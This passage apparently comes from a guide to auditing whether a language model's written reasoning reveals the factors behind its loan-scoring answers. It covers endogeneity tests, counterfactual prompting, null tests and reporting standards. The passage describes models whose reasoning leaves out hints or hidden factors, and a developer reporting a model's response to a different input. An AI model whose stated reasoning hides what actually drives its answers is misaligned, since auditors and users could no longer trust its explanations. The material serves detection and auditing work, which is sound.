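Another option is to combine two experiments. In case A, editing the factor raises the score by 1.1 and the stated reason by 0.6. The layout experiment separately shows that each unit of the stated reason raises the score by 1.00. The indirect effect is then 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.6, which leaves 0.5 for the direct effect, the same split as in the mediation analysis. But this again assumes that the layout affects the score only through the stated reason. If the layout also had a direct effect of 0.20, the auditor would estimate an indirect effect of 0.84 and a direct effect of 0.26.

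More data can therefore make up for limited access in some audits but not all. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found something similar in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, when they trained neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. When the task was to estimate how differently small classifiers treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the classifiers' internals. But access was decisive for detecting when a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. Testing whether religion affects the model's answers resembles the first task because it mostly requires enough pairs, while finding out how religion affects them usually requires more access.

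### When to use the endogeneity test

The endogeneity test is the only one of the three main methods that doesn't need a named factor. Replacing the reasoning with dots doesn't need one either, but it shows only whether the answer depends on the reasoning. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced reasoning that had left out a hint, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings. In those cases, the answer depended on the reasoning even though the reasoning was incomplete.

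An auditor who has no particular factor in mind should still look for candidates before turning to the endogeneity test. Searching with another language model takes little effort, and the auditor can then test each candidate directly. The endogeneity test makes more sense after such a search has failed, or when the likely factor is inside the model and nobody can edit it.

Even then, a rejection does not identify the hidden factor, though it can narrow the search. In case A, the part of the stated reason that the layout does not explain has a correlation of about 0.69 with the hidden factor. The auditor could compare files where the reasoning relied on income much more than expected with files where it relied on income much less than expected, and look for what distinguishes the two groups. The auditor should then test any candidate factor with counterfactual prompting on fresh files, since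 two groups of loan applications will always differ in some way by chance.

### What to report

The reader of an audit needs to know whether the test could have detected a hidden factor and whether it would have given a negative result if there were none. Kaplan's 2026 study of techniques for running models more efficiently checked for this with a null test on two samples of the same model, where there is no true effect, and with positive controls, where there is a known effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts that study's method.

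An auditor who can rerun the model can do a null test on a single loan file. They run the file 400 times, with the income details at the top in a random half of the runs, and regress the score on the stated reason and the layout. The applicant is the same in every run, so applicant traits can't cause differences in the score. If the chance differences in the reasoning and the answer are independent, a valid layout should have a coefficient of zero. A layout with a direct effect of 0.20 would have a coefficient about 3.1 standard errors from zero. The test can therefore expose a leak that would be undetectable with one answer per file. Coding errors can also produce a nonzero coefficient. A layout might leak in some files and not others, so the auditor should repeat the test on several files.

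As a positive control, the auditor can randomly select half of the files, add an instruction that makes the model both stress income and favour the applicant, and check that the endogeneity test rejects.

A developer who wants to report that nothing is missing needs more evidence than a failure to reject the null hypothesis. Kaplan's study also set bounds in advance for what counts as a negligible difference, and an auditor could do the same for the gap between the two estimates. In the numerical model, showing that the gap is smaller than 0.10 in either direction would take about 2,600 files and would still not rule out cases B and D.

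A report of an endogeneity test should disclose:

1. The model's exact version and settings, and whether the coder read the original reasoning or a summary.
2. The rule for coding each stated reason, whether the coder saw the answers, and how often a second coder agreed.
3. The instrument, the reasons for thinking it valid, and the smallest leak that would overturn the result.
4. The number of files, the number of answers per file, and the first-stage F with clustered standard errors.
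5. Both estimates with their standard errors, the version of the test, and whether the auditor chose it in advance.
6. Every stated reason and instrument the auditor tried, including those that showed nothing.
7. The weakest hidden factor that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.
8. The results of the null test and the positive control.
9. After a rejection, what the auditor did to rule out coding errors, a prior leaning and effects that vary across files.
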